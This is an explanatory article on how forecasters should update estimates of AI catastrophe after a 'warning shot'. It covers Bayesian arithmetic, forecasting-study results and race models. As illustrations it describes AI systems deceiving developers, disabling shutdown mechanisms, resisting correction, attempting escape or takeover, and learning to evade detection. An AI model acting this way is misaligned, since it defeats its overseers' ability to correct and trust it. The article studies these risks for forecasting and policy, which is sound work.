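# Conditioning AI catastrophe estimates on whether warning shots occur

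## Conditional catastrophe estimates and the idea of a warning shot

A conditional catastrophe estimate is a forecaster's probability that advanced AI will end in disaster, assuming that some earlier event has happened. One such event is a "warning shot", a serious AI failure that the world survives and might learn from. Suppose that someone who puts 21% on human extinction from AI by 2100 learns that a serious AI failure will happen before the end of 2030. They might raise their estimate because the failure suggests that AI systems are harder to control than people had hoped, or lower it because governments and companies may take precautions after an accident that they would not have taken before it. Forecasters disagree about which way the estimate should move, and some would leave it roughly where it was.

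A catastrophe here means the final outcome to which the forecaster assigns a probability, such as AI causing human extinction by 2100. Forecasting studies write it as U, for "ultimate question". Many writers instead use the term "existential catastrophe", which covers both extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that writers use that term in different ways. Extinction is easier to forecast because nobody has to decide how much potential a surviving civilization has lost.

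A warning shot (W) is a serious but non-catastrophic AI failure that comes before any catastrophe and could change what people believe or do. Not-W means that no such failure happens in the stated period. If the period runs to the end of 2030, not-W still allows for a failure in 2031.

Forecasters are unsure about both alignment difficulty and takeoff speed. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Part of the difficulty is that developers select systems that perform well in training, and a system that wanted influence for its own ends would also perform well, because doing so would help it gain influence. In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such systems. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability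 to far beyond it. A takeoff that lasts weeks leaves much less time for a survivable failure to occur, or for people to respond to one, than a takeoff that lasts ten years.

### Where the term comes from

People who worked on existential risk were already using the phrase "warning shot" by 2015. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), a blog post on the research behind the Open Philanthropy Project's grants, Nick Beckstead compared a "level 1 event", which kills hundreds of millions of people, with a "level 2 event", which ends in extinction. He argued that level 1 events matter a great deal for the very long-term future because civilization might never fully recover from one. One counterargument he listed, which he had heard in conversations, was that if civilization survives a level 1 event, people may treat it as a warning shot and prepare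 better for a level 2 event.

Beckstead was not persuaded. He noted that the 1918 influenza pandemic still comes up in arguments for biosecurity but did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons, and that a level 1 event would do enormous harm in return for readiness against one type of disaster. A reader suggested in the comments that a disaster caused by failed coordination might teach people to coordinate better in general. Beckstead doubted this because coordination failures had probably played a major part in many wars, and those wars did not seem to have made climate change much easier to handle. The same doubt applies to AI, since a wave of automated fraud might lead to new rules on fraud without reducing the chance that a far more capable system escapes human control.

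Christiano used the term "warning shot" for AI in 2019. He expected AI systems to fail badly from time to time (an automated corporation might take the money and run) and thought that the world might not manage to respond "until we have a clear warning shot". He also thought that if developers get good at catching small failures early, medium-sized ones may never happen, which could leave people without a warning about the larger problem.

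A year later the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, in governments and in AI research, much more worried about existential risk from AI. He required it to change the minds of more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive. His example was an AI about as smart as a very smart politician that tries to take over the world but succeeds only in North Korea. One commenter pointed out that a very well-written book could meet this definition. Another thought the threshold was too high, because COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about pandemics that threaten human survival. By contrast, *What is a "warning shot"?*, an explainer for newcomers to AI safety, gives COVID-19 as a possible example.

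The *Warning shot* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, calls the book a "warning sign" and reserves "warning shot" for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by making people more worried about later ones. This definition is close to useless for a forecaster because it assumes that the event reduces risk, which is the point in dispute. Kokotajlo's definition has a milder form of the same problem, since an event counts only once it has changed enough minds.

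A forecast needs an event that people can recognise without knowing what came after it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (summer 2026) partly meets this need by defining a warning shot as an event that could persuade people who are waiting for more evidence, often by doing less-than-existential harm. The paper counts a warning shot as successful only if effective action follows, so a forecaster can think a warning shot is likely and a successful one unlikely. How much damage should count, and of what kind, remains open, and the answer can change the estimates considerably.

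### Warning shots and fire alarms

People sometimes call a warning shot a "fire alarm", but the idea behind that term is different. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. They asked groups of three students to complete a questionnaire in a room that then began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even when it made them cough. In follow-up experiments, students responded 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference.

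On Yudkowsky's reading, the students held back because they did not want to look foolish in front of one another. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. He calls this common knowledge, and it makes leaving the building socially safe. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, he expected many signs that people could always dispute, but no equivalent of a fire alarm.

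The researcher Katja Grace (2021) restated his claim as a prediction that no AI development will make it common knowledge that alarm about AGI is acceptable instead of embarrassing. In *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, she disputed the analogy behind it, objecting that people often ignore real fire alarms and that the main function of these alarms is not to create common knowledge.

In practice, warning shots and fire alarms can occur separately. A failure may be strong evidence of danger to the few engineers who have read the logs while everyone else disputes it or has never heard of it, which makes it a warning shot but not a fire alarm. The reverse can also happen. Some people saw the release of ChatGPT, which was a product launch rather than a failure, as having some of the features of a fire alarm. A forecaster who expects a warning shot to reduce risk through a large public response is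 therefore usually predicting both that the failure will happen and that people will come to agree on what it meant.

### The arithmetic

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. P(U|W), read "the probability of U given W", is the share of W's probability in which U also happens:

P(U|W) = P(U and W) / P(W)

A conditional estimate assumes that people learn that a warning shot, W, happened in the ordinary course of events. It can differ considerably from an interventional estimate, which assumes that someone intervened to cause W, because a staged failure is not evidence of how dangerous AI already was.

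Either W happens in the stated period or it does not. The overall probability of catastrophe is therefore an average of the two conditional probabilities, with the chance of each case as its weight:

P(U) = P(W) × P(U|W) + P(not-W) × P(U|not-W)

A forecaster might give a 40% chance of a warning shot by the end of 2030, and a chance of extinction by 2100 of 15% if one occurs by then and 25% if not. The overall estimate of extinction is then 0.40 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.21, or 21%. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 400 would have a warning shot, and 60 of those would end in extinction. The other 600 would have none, and 150 of those would end in extinction, for a total of 210.

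A warning shot would lower this forecaster's estimate from 21% to 15%, while a quiet period up to the end of 2030 would raise it slightly, to 25%. The overall estimate cannot lie outside the two conditional ones, which gives a quick first check on whether someone's answers are consistent.

The arithmetic works equally well if a warning shot raises the estimate. A second forecaster might also put 40% on a warning shot but give a 30% chance of extinction if it comes and 15% if it does not. The total is again 21% (0.12 + 0.09). Although the two forecasters agree on the overall risk and on the chance of a warning shot, if one occurred, the first forecaster's estimate of extinction would be half the second's.

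### Why forecasters give conditional estimates

One reason to ask for conditional estimates is that they can reveal disagreements, like the one between these two forecasters, that don't show up in overall estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project that brought together 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the risk from AI over the next century. The Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 to find out why experts and generalists had disagreed so much in a tournament the previous summer. Similarly, Ajeya Cotra (2022) noted in *Without specific countermeasures* that discussions about the likelihood of an AI takeover often turn into discussions about how others would respond to warning signs.

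Another reason to condition estimates on warning shots is to help with planning. *Preparing for a warning shot* describes an older view, associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that preparing for one is basically pointless because it will be too late to act by the time the evidence arrives, so all the work has to be done beforehand. The case for that view looks weaker if AI improves gradually or unevenly. Someone who puts 40% on a warning shot has reason to prepare both for a world that has just had one and for a world that has not. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that crises create opportunities for new policy, and that policymakers often adopt whatever is ready and looks easy.

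Conditional estimates also commit people in advance. The essayist Gwern objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", in a passage quoted by a commenter under Holly Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. He argues that what one person considers a warning shot, another may dismiss as a minor, easily patched bug. If he is right, people will tend to interpret an incident to suit the views they already held. Writing down a number beforehand does not prevent this, but it makes a change in someone's position visible, provided that the forecaster also agreed on what would count as a warning shot.

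### Evidence and cause

A warning shot can affect the estimate in two ways. First, it is evidence that alignment is hard, because serious failures should be more common if it is. Second, it can change what people do. Regulators may impose tests or limits, developers may delay a release, and researchers may move to work on the problem, all of which could make catastrophe less likely. But some responses could make catastrophe more likely. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* raises the possibility that an AI-caused pandemic would become an excuse to speed up AI development, for the sake of better defences against the next one.

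A single figure for P(U|W) combines what the warning shot reveals about the risk with how the response to it changes the risk. The 15% in the example could come from a forecaster who would learn little from the failure and expects a modest response, or from one who would be alarmed by it but expects sweeping measures to follow.

Some forecasters think a warning shot should raise the estimate, because they expect the response to reduce the risk by less than the new evidence of danger increases it. Others think it should lower the estimate, because people who have lived through a smaller disaster will then take the precautions that prevent a larger one. Elmore often hears this hope from her own side and rejects it. Others would change the estimate little, either because they already expected such failures or because they doubt that any of them will produce an adequate response.

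## The view that a warning shot should raise the estimate

People who would raise their estimate after a warning shot give most weight to what it reveals. It may be evidence that alignment is hard or that developers are careless, and either makes catastrophe more likely. Nobody can observe alignment difficulty directly, so forecasters have to infer it from how AI systems behave. A warning shot may not make the world any more dangerous, but it gives forecasters more reason to think the world was already dangerous.

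### The update in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

P(hard|W) / P(easy|W) = P(hard) / P(easy) × P(W|hard) / P(W|easy)

The left-hand side is the odds that alignment is hard once a warning shot has happened (the posterior odds). The first term on the right is the odds beforehand (the prior odds). The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a warning shot is if alignment is hard than if it is easy.

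Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard, and expects a warning shot by the end of 2030 with 60% probability if it is hard and 30% if it is easy. Out of 1,000 possible futures, alignment is hard in 300, and 180 of those have a warning shot. It is easy in the other 700, and 210 of those have one. Alignment is therefore hard in 180 of the 390 futures with a warning shot, so seeing one should raise the forecaster's probability that alignment is hard from 30% to about 46%.

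Alignment is still more likely to be easy than hard after this update, but the estimate of catastrophe rises substantially. If the forecaster puts extinction at 56% when alignment is hard and 6% when it is easy, the overall estimate rises from 21% before the warning shot to 29% after it. The second figure assumes that nobody behaves differently because of the failure. A good enough response could bring the estimate below 21%.

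The same calculation works for carelessness, with "careless" and "careful" in place of "hard" and "easy". A forecaster who blames the failure on one sloppy company might raise the estimate by less, since sloppiness is probably easier to fix than a deep technical problem.

### Which failures are informative

The likelihood ratio depends heavily on what went wrong. Suppose an AI system hides its actions from its developers to keep pursuing a goal they would not approve of. If alignment is easy, ordinary training should remove this behaviour, and cases should be rare. If alignment is hard, training may mostly teach the system to look honest. A forecaster who puts the chance of such a case at 30% in the hard world and 5% in the easy one has a likelihood ratio of 6, which would raise the 30% prior on the hard world to 72%.

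Developers expect to make mistakes and plan to fix them by retraining the system or switching it off. A system that resists correction, for example by disabling its shutdown mechanism, casts doubt on this backup plan as well as on the original training.

Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent the wrong permissions and the agent deletes patient records. This could easily happen in either world. If the probabilities were 80% and 75%, the forecaster would move only from 30% to 31%. Ordinary software bugs are similarly weak evidence. Human misuse also reveals little about alignment, because a system that helps a criminal write malware is doing what its user wants. The number of people harmed is therefore a poor guide to how much an incident reveals about alignment. A long run of misconfigured systems would, however, be decent evidence that developers are careless.

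Some forecasts fit this distinction. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is the full report on a 2023 collaboration in which experts and generalists estimated how various events by 2030 would change their probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. In the "concerned" group, experts worried about AI, the median was 30% if developers tried to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour, and about 18% if this did not happen. For a cyberattack that killed or injured at least 100 people, the median was 21% either way. The study's data files, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, include the example of a forecaster whose estimate would stay at 3% after such an attack.

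However, evidence of goal-seeking doesn't always change people's estimates. Another question was about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and freedom from interference. The concerned group thought it 65% likely that researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this in different domains by 2030, but their median estimate of catastrophe was again 21% whether or not that happened. One participant explained that "this is not very difficult to demonstrate". If researchers could produce the demonstrations whether or not a catastrophe was coming, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that the question's wording was partly responsible, since both groups considered the underlying idea important.

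People can also read the same question differently. If asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system holding out against powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine an incident that only technically meets the criteria. Their likelihood ratios would then be for two different events.

How a failure is discovered also matters. Some of the concerned participants said they would be less worried if evaluators found by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation, because this would show that the evaluations were working. A failure that developers catch in testing can be evidence both that alignment is hard and that the developers are careful.

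After a real incident, it may be hard to tell what kind of failure occurred. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, nobody can analyze in detail what goes wrong inside an AI's mind, because AIs are "grown and not crafted". If engineers cannot tell whether a system deceived them or made a mistake, a forecaster should use a likelihood ratio between the one for deception and the one for an ordinary bug.

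### Why sceptics might move the most

The case for raising the estimate may be strongest for people who now think the risk is tiny. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the sceptics in the 2023 study were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but would change their minds if real systems showed dangerous capabilities. Their median estimate of existential catastrophe was about 0.1%, and it would rise to 1.3% if AI systems caused two disasters by 2030, each killing many people and the second killing more than the first.

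The sceptics gave this only about a 0.2% chance. They had argued that AI was unlikely to do substantial harm by 2030, and that society would respond well to early signs of harm. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, two escalating disasters would suggest that the sceptics were wrong on both counts. The second disaster would be evidence of a poor response because people would have had a chance to learn from the first. A series of failures can therefore be evidence about institutions as well as AI, and a forecaster who was relying on a good response would have to raise the estimate for that reason too.

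### Systems that overrate their chances

One objection is that the first AI systems to misbehave badly may not be representative of later ones. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, which economists call the winner's curse. Similarly, if several AI systems might try to escape human control, the first to try is likely to be one that badly overrates its chances. Such a system is probably not very capable, so its attempt may look clumsy and seem to reveal little about the stronger systems that could cause a catastrophe.

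But a clumsy attempt is still evidence about the system's goals, even if the clumsiness is evidence that its abilities are limited. A more capable system with the same goals would be more dangerous. The objection also need not change the size of the update. Suppose that half of the systems that want to escape misjudge their chances badly enough to try, whether alignment is hard or easy. This roughly halves the probability of a visible attempt, from 60% to 30% if alignment is hard and from 30% to 15% if it is easy. The likelihood ratio is still 2, so the forecaster should still move from 30% to 46%.

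The objection is stronger if the system's weakness also explains why it misbehaved. For example, if a system causes havoc because it misunderstood an instruction that a more capable system would have understood, the failure is close to an ordinary bug, and the estimate should barely change.

It is also unclear how far the auction analogy applies. Experienced bidders know about the winner's curse and bid less to allow for it, and AI developers likewise try to stop their systems from doing anything drastic. If developers block most early attempts but their monitoring falls behind as AI improves, the first system to get past them could be very capable. It might even succeed, in which case there would be no warning shot. A system that judged its chances accurately would also have reason to hide its goals and wait. But if a clumsy system does get through, its developers' safeguards were probably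 poor, which is another reason to raise the estimate.

### Forecasters who already expected a failure

Another objection is that a failure should not alarm someone who saw it coming. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar pattern, in which many people who had not been worried about AI became much more worried when systems like GPT-4 came out. He thinks this is reasonable if the new model surprised them. But a good Bayesian who now puts a low probability on catastrophe probably shouldn't be able to predict that the next model will have this effect on them, because if they know it will, they should already be more worried.

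This puts a limit on how far a warning shot can raise an estimate. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, note that the estimate after an event cannot be higher than the original estimate divided by the probability of the event:

P(U|W) ≤ P(U) / P(W)

Someone who puts 21% on extinction and 90% on a warning shot can therefore raise their extinction estimate to at most about 23% after one occurs. If they had put only 39% on a warning shot, as in the earlier example, their estimate could in principle rise to 54%.

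Experts in the same study gave a 66% chance to an incident by 2030 in which a leading developer's AI system behaved deceptively, and on average would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by only 1.1 if it happened. The superforecasters, who were much less worried about AI to begin with, gave the incident a 32% chance and would multiply their estimate by 3.2. One would expect this pattern if the experts had already allowed for such failures. But only five experts and eight superforecasters answered the question, so one unusual answer could change either average a lot.

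The reply to this objection is that people usually expect some failure without knowing which one. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a warning shot of any kind at 90% if alignment is hard and 80% if it is easy. Learning only that one has happened would raise their probability that alignment is hard from 30% to about 33%. Learning that the system had deceived its developers for months would give them much more specific evidence, and could raise it close to the 72% in the deception example. An estimate conditional on "a warning shot" averages over all the failures that would count, so it can move very little even if the forecaster would find some of those failures extremely alarming.

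### Why did experts expect bad news?

In August 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary of *Conditional Trees* on the EA Forum, with a diagram of how experts would change their estimates of the probability of extinction after an "administrative disempowerment" warning shot. In such an event, AI systems would restrict many people's lives by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election, or by freezing the assets of at least 1% of its population for over a year. The experts' average estimate was 17%, and on average they would multiply it by 1.9, to about 32%, if the event happened.

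A reader commented that, if he understood the diagram correctly, the experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely with the warning shot as without it. He thought a warning shot might make leaders and the public take the risk seriously enough to outweigh the evidence of danger. He asked whether the experts expected little response, had not considered how people would respond, or had something else in mind.

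The Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, so it did not want anyone to read too much into a single number. Five had answered this one, and one of them considered the event only 5% likely but would have tripled their estimate if it happened. Without that person, the average multiplier would still be about 1.6, so the increase does not depend on one outlier, though four people are hardly a representative sample. The Institute hoped to get more data from public forecasting platforms, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast extinction conditional on four of the study's events.

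The second explanation was that the type of event mattered. A warning shot in which people lose access to their money or their vote might not provoke a reaction that reduces risk, or might be particularly hard to recover from. This seems plausible to the extent that the event is already a partial loss of human control. If this explanation is correct, the result does not apply to other warning shots, such as an accident that kills many people and then ends.

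Finally, the Institute pointed to its 2023 study, whose concerned group overlapped substantially with these experts. That group would have lowered its estimate after the two escalating disasters, mostly for the reasons the reader gave. The results might differ because the types of event differed, or because the few experts who got the disempowerment question were unusually pessimistic about how society would respond.

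The 2023 results are less clear than this reply suggests, because Rosenberg and colleagues asked about escalating disasters twice, with opposite results. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 17% if the disasters happened and 23% if they did not. In a version that took about ten minutes, the median was 37% if they happened and again 23% if they did not.

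## The view that a warning shot should lower the estimate

Some forecasters would lower their estimate after a warning shot, as some of the concerned participants would have done after escalating disasters. They can agree that the failure is bad news about AI, but they expect the response to outweigh it.

### Who expects people to learn from early failures

In 2019 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed several prominent researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, reported that their optimism often came from believing that AI would develop gradually and that people would fix problems as they found them. The safety researcher Rohin Shah gave this as his main reason. He expected AI systems to fail in survivable ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, "and presumably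 we will learn from that".

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. He wrote that most of his optimism came from doubting the arguments for AI risk and from expecting warning signs that the machine-learning field would not ignore. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued similarly in 2020 that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic.

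Replying to Kokotajlo under *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, Christiano predicted that AI employees would embezzle funds, AI assistants would threaten their users and AI soldiers would desert. He expected most people to then recognize a serious problem, and many to work on it because AI that behaved this way would not be very useful. On this view, developers would have commercial reasons to respond even if they cared little about extinction.

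Christiano also thought that people paid little attention to AI risk because the case for it was not yet very compelling. If he is right, better evidence should change their behaviour. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, believe that the case is already compelling, so they see people's current neglect of it as a reason to expect that they would neglect a warning shot too.

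### From an incident to a lower risk

A warning shot can reduce risk only if people notice the failure, attribute it to AI and understand what it means. People with power then have to change their priorities and adopt effective measures in time.

Warning shots can be hard to notice. Leicht points out in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that near-misses rarely make national headlines. If an AI agent tried to order a pathogen and the seller became suspicious at the last moment, specialists would be alarmed but the politics would hardly change. Even a disaster might not help if AI's role came to light too late. An amateur's AI-assisted cyberattack could look like the work of a very capable group of hackers, and politicians might have moved on by the time investigators worked out what had happened. Leicht therefore wants policy organisations to invest in identifying AI's role quickly.

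People also have to draw a general enough lesson. Christiano thought developers would probably eliminate the more obvious failures one by one, leaving only systems that are patient and treacherous. The earlier failures serve as a warning about those systems only if people are willing to generalise far enough. If they aren't, the response may be as narrow as the new fraud rules in the earlier example.

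Governments can change their priorities quickly after a shock. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* cites Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Within a year, the US Congress passed a law that put billions of dollars into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled.

With AI, it may not be enough for one government or company to change course. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith warned that some developers might press on after a warning shot because they thought the risk was lower than others did or would accept more of it for profit or power. Their progress would put pressure on the cautious developers. A warning shot therefore has to convince nearly all the leading developers, or someone who can restrain the rest.

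Carlsmith would prefer warning shots to come early, other things equal, because weaker systems are easier to control and researchers would have more time to work on the problem. A company can recall a product within days but might need years to find a better training method. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* adds that people could pass the point of no return without realising it, so a failure that seemed early might come too late to serve as a warning.

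*AI Safety* (2024) contains a different argument for early failures, using the analogy of a rock climber who is certain to fall. If she is four feet up, giving her chalk for her hands only means she will fall from higher. Similarly, if an AI failure is certain and would be worse in a more powerful system, a safety measure that only delays the first failure does harm. This is a reason to prefer an early failure even if nobody learns from it. However, the argument depends on the failure being certain. Safety measures could still be worth having if they might prevent the failure or allow enough time to make it less severe.

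The last requirement, that the measures work, may be the hardest to meet. Carlsmith notes that if developers train a system by penalising the lies they catch, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. More capable systems should also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will detect. Visible failures could then become rarer without any improvement in alignment, and people might wrongly conclude that the measures had worked.

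Shah expected the machine-learning field to solve the underlying problems, and thought this was a likely crux of his disagreement with more pessimistic researchers. Bergal had the impression that MIRI researchers expected people to hack around problems and redeploy the systems. She suggested looking at how technology companies had fixed software faults, particularly when doing so hurt their short-term profits.

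### Responses that increase the risk

A response can also do harm. Leicht compares a badly aimed one to the Maginot Line. France stepped up work on these fortifications as Germany became more threatening in the 1930s, but the German army went around them in 1940. A stock-market panic caused by a deepfake might similarly lead to rushed deepfake rules that do nothing about more dangerous systems. Leicht suspects that the first shock has the largest political effect, because by the next one parties have taken their positions and laws have already been passed. If so, a minor incident could use up much of the opportunity that a more relevant one would have created.

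Another bad response is secrecy. If regulators punish the first company that reports a serious failure, other companies have a reason to hide theirs. Governments might also classify incidents that involve military systems. Either would make the next failure harder to notice and learn from.

A warning shot could also speed up a race between developers. Sputnik led the United States to spend more on catching up with the Soviet Union, and a government that sees a rival's AI do something frightening may decide it needs a more powerful AI of its own.

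Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a game-theoretic model to explain why fear of catastrophe might not slow such a race. Two developers are competing to deploy AGI. The prize is worth V, deployment costs I, and the probability that the AGI is safe is π. The loser receives a share S of the prize, and each developer suffers a loss D if there is a catastrophe, whoever caused it. Their expected payoffs are:

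Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Going second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A developer prefers to go first once the top line is larger than the bottom one. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels, and each developer deploys as soon as the prize reaches:

V = I / (π(1 − 2S))

Suppose that deployment costs I = 10, the AGI has a π = 80% chance of being safe, each developer would lose D = 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes everything. Each developer will deploy once the prize is worth 12.5. A social planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until it was worth (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π, which is 62.5. If a warning shot convinced everyone that each developer would lose 200, the planner would wait until the prize was worth 112.5, but the developers would still deploy at 12.5.

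Tan concludes that a warning shot on its own would do little to slow the race, and could speed it up if each developer thought its own AI was safer than its rival's. A warning shot would help if it led to financial penalties for unsafe deployment or an agreement to share the prize. In the example with a cost of 100, giving the loser 40% of the prize would make the developers wait as long as the planner.

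The warning shot in Tan's argument changes only how bad people think a catastrophe would be. A warning shot that showed alignment is hard should also lower their estimate of π. If the estimate fell from 80% to 50%, the developers would wait until the prize was worth 20. This is some improvement, but the planner would then wait until it was worth 220.

The result also depends heavily on the winner taking nearly everything. Shah thought that racing slightly faster would gain a developer only slightly more power while adding to the risk of extinction, which would leave everyone worse off. He said he would worry more if people disagreed about whether the risk was real, or if racing made a decisive advantage much more likely. A warning shot could remove that disagreement, but it would not reduce the advantage of winning. Timing may matter too. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025)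 of the choice developers face before a race begins, in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. A warning shot might therefore do more good if it comes before developers have committed to racing.

### Safer than the same world, or safer than average?

People who say that warning shots reduce risk may mean that a warning shot makes a given world safer than it would otherwise have been, or that worlds with warning shots are safer on average than worlds without them. The steps from incident to response support the first claim, which is causal. But learning of a warning shot should lower the estimate only if the second claim is true, that is, if P(U|W) is smaller than P(U|not-W).

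The earlier example of a forecaster with a 30% prior on alignment being hard shows that one of these claims can be true while the other is false. With no response, the probability of extinction was 29% in the futures with a warning shot. Alignment is hard in only 120 of the 610 futures without one, so the probability of extinction there is about 16%. Suppose the response to a warning shot cuts the risk by a quarter, from 29% to 22%. The causal claim is then true, because the warning shot has made those futures safer, but they are still more dangerous on average than the futures without one.

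The warning shot would lower this forecaster's estimate only if the response cut the risk by about 46% on average, counting the cases where people do nothing useful. The forecaster would have to be more than 90% confident of a successful response if success would halve the risk, or about 57% confident if it would cut the risk by 80%. Even 57% is demanding, because if success required people to understand the failure, change their priorities and act in time, each step would need a probability of about 83%, given that the earlier ones had succeeded.

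If the failure reveals little, a much weaker response can be enough to lower the estimate. For the hospital agent that deletes patient records, a 14% cut in risk would be enough. The case for lowering the estimate is therefore strongest for failures that frighten people but from which forecasters learn little new about alignment. Unfortunately, these may also be the failures that lead to measures against the wrong problem, such as stricter rules on hospital software.

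Worlds with warning shots could also be safer on average for reasons unrelated to how people respond to them. For example, a slow takeoff leaves more time for survivable failures and may be less dangerous anyway. A forecaster might then treat a warning shot as evidence of a slow takeoff and lower the estimate, even without expecting anyone to learn from it.

### Preparing the response in advance

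*Preparing for a warning shot*, written in 2026, treats uncertainty about the response as a reason to prepare for it. There would be little reason to prepare if warning shots always led to good policies or if nothing could improve the response, but preparation could make a large difference if the response could easily be good or bad. Suppose that the chance of extinction after a warning shot is 20% with a good response and 40% with a bad one. Raising the probability of a good response from 50% to 60% would then lower the overall chance of extinction after a warning shot from 30% to 28%.

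Worlds with warning shots could be much more dangerous than average and still be good places to reduce risk, so this argument does not require them to be safer. The post also suggests deciding how to respond before the details of the incident are known, when panic and self-interest have less influence. It warns that expecting warning shots could tempt people to exaggerate weak evidence or even cause an incident, and says that serious work on preparation should discourage this.

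*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for research on emergency plans for AI projects and the US government, and on which warning shots would matter to which decision-makers. It also asks how to make the long-term response cover the full range of risks, not just the kind revealed by the warning shot. An article in Lawfare, which treats Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning shot, recommends that the US government hire more technical staff, build resilience to misuse and standardise how it evaluates open-source models. Without this capacity, it argues, officials who face another jump in capabilities like this may have to choose between a crackdown and accepting the new model.

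According to the If Anyone Builds It website, if an early disaster did lead people to stop the race to superintelligence, it would probably be because they had already begun to worry about superintelligence. If so, a forecaster who expects a warning shot to reduce risk should look at how worried people are beforehand and whether anyone has a workable plan ready.

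## The view that warning shots should change the estimate little

Many of the people most worried about AI expect a warning shot to make little difference. They argue that it may not come in time, that people may fail to recognise it, or that they may recognise it and still do too little. Each argument can be right even if the others are wrong.

### Warning shots may not come in time

If Anyone Builds It argues that a warning shot would almost certainly have to come from a system much weaker than one capable of killing everyone, because an AI that capable is unlikely to make a clumsy mistake that lets people switch it off in time. Weaker systems may not do anything clearly alarming either, because the harm an AI does need not grow in proportion to its ability.

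Besides the possibility of gradual progress, *Preparing for a warning shot* gives two reasons to expect visible failures from weaker systems. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a model that expects to lose its current goals might make a desperate takeover attempt before it is ready. Models are also much better at some tasks than at others, so one that is excellent at hacking might misunderstand another part of a takeover and fail in public. A reader later commented that the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed to fit the post's description of a warning shot.

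In a comment on the EA Forum, a MIRI staff member roughly estimated a 12% chance that AI ever causes an event about as sudden as the September 11 attacks and at least a tenth as shocking and deadly. They put 6% on such an event happening more than six years before AGI destroys or saves the world, and 10% on one happening in the last six years. (These add up to more than 12% because both could happen.) On these numbers, even if there is a warning shot, the chance of having one more than six years ahead is only 50%.

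This argument is about P(W) and when a warning shot would come, and it doesn't show that P(U|W) should be close to P(U). A forecaster can think a warning shot is very unlikely and still expect to be far more or far less worried after one. If a warning shot came after the last chance to prevent a catastrophe, and the forecaster knew this, the estimate should rise to nearly 100%.

### People may not recognise a warning shot

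Gwern's remark that a warning shot is a conclusion comes from *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, which discusses how people reacted to Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Sydney threatened to kill users or report them to the police. People found this funny because Sydney could do neither, and after several patches they got used to it and made memes about it. Gwern expects AI's early attempts at deception to look just as amateurish. A small child's death threats are funny because almost all children grow up to be moral adults, but nobody has the same assurance about AI.

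He also considers the usual idea of a warning shot circular. People say they will believe in a risk once they see an event that convinces them of it, but they rarely specify the event. After a near miss, one person concludes that disaster was close and another that the danger was exaggerated, since nothing bad happened. Inquiries into industrial accidents often find many earlier faults that people had learned to ignore for the same reason. Safety researchers call this "normalization of deviance".

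The accident inquiries are weaker evidence than they seem, because investigators write reports on the steel plants that blew up, not on the ones where somebody noticed a fault and fixed it. The reports therefore cannot show how often people ignore warnings.

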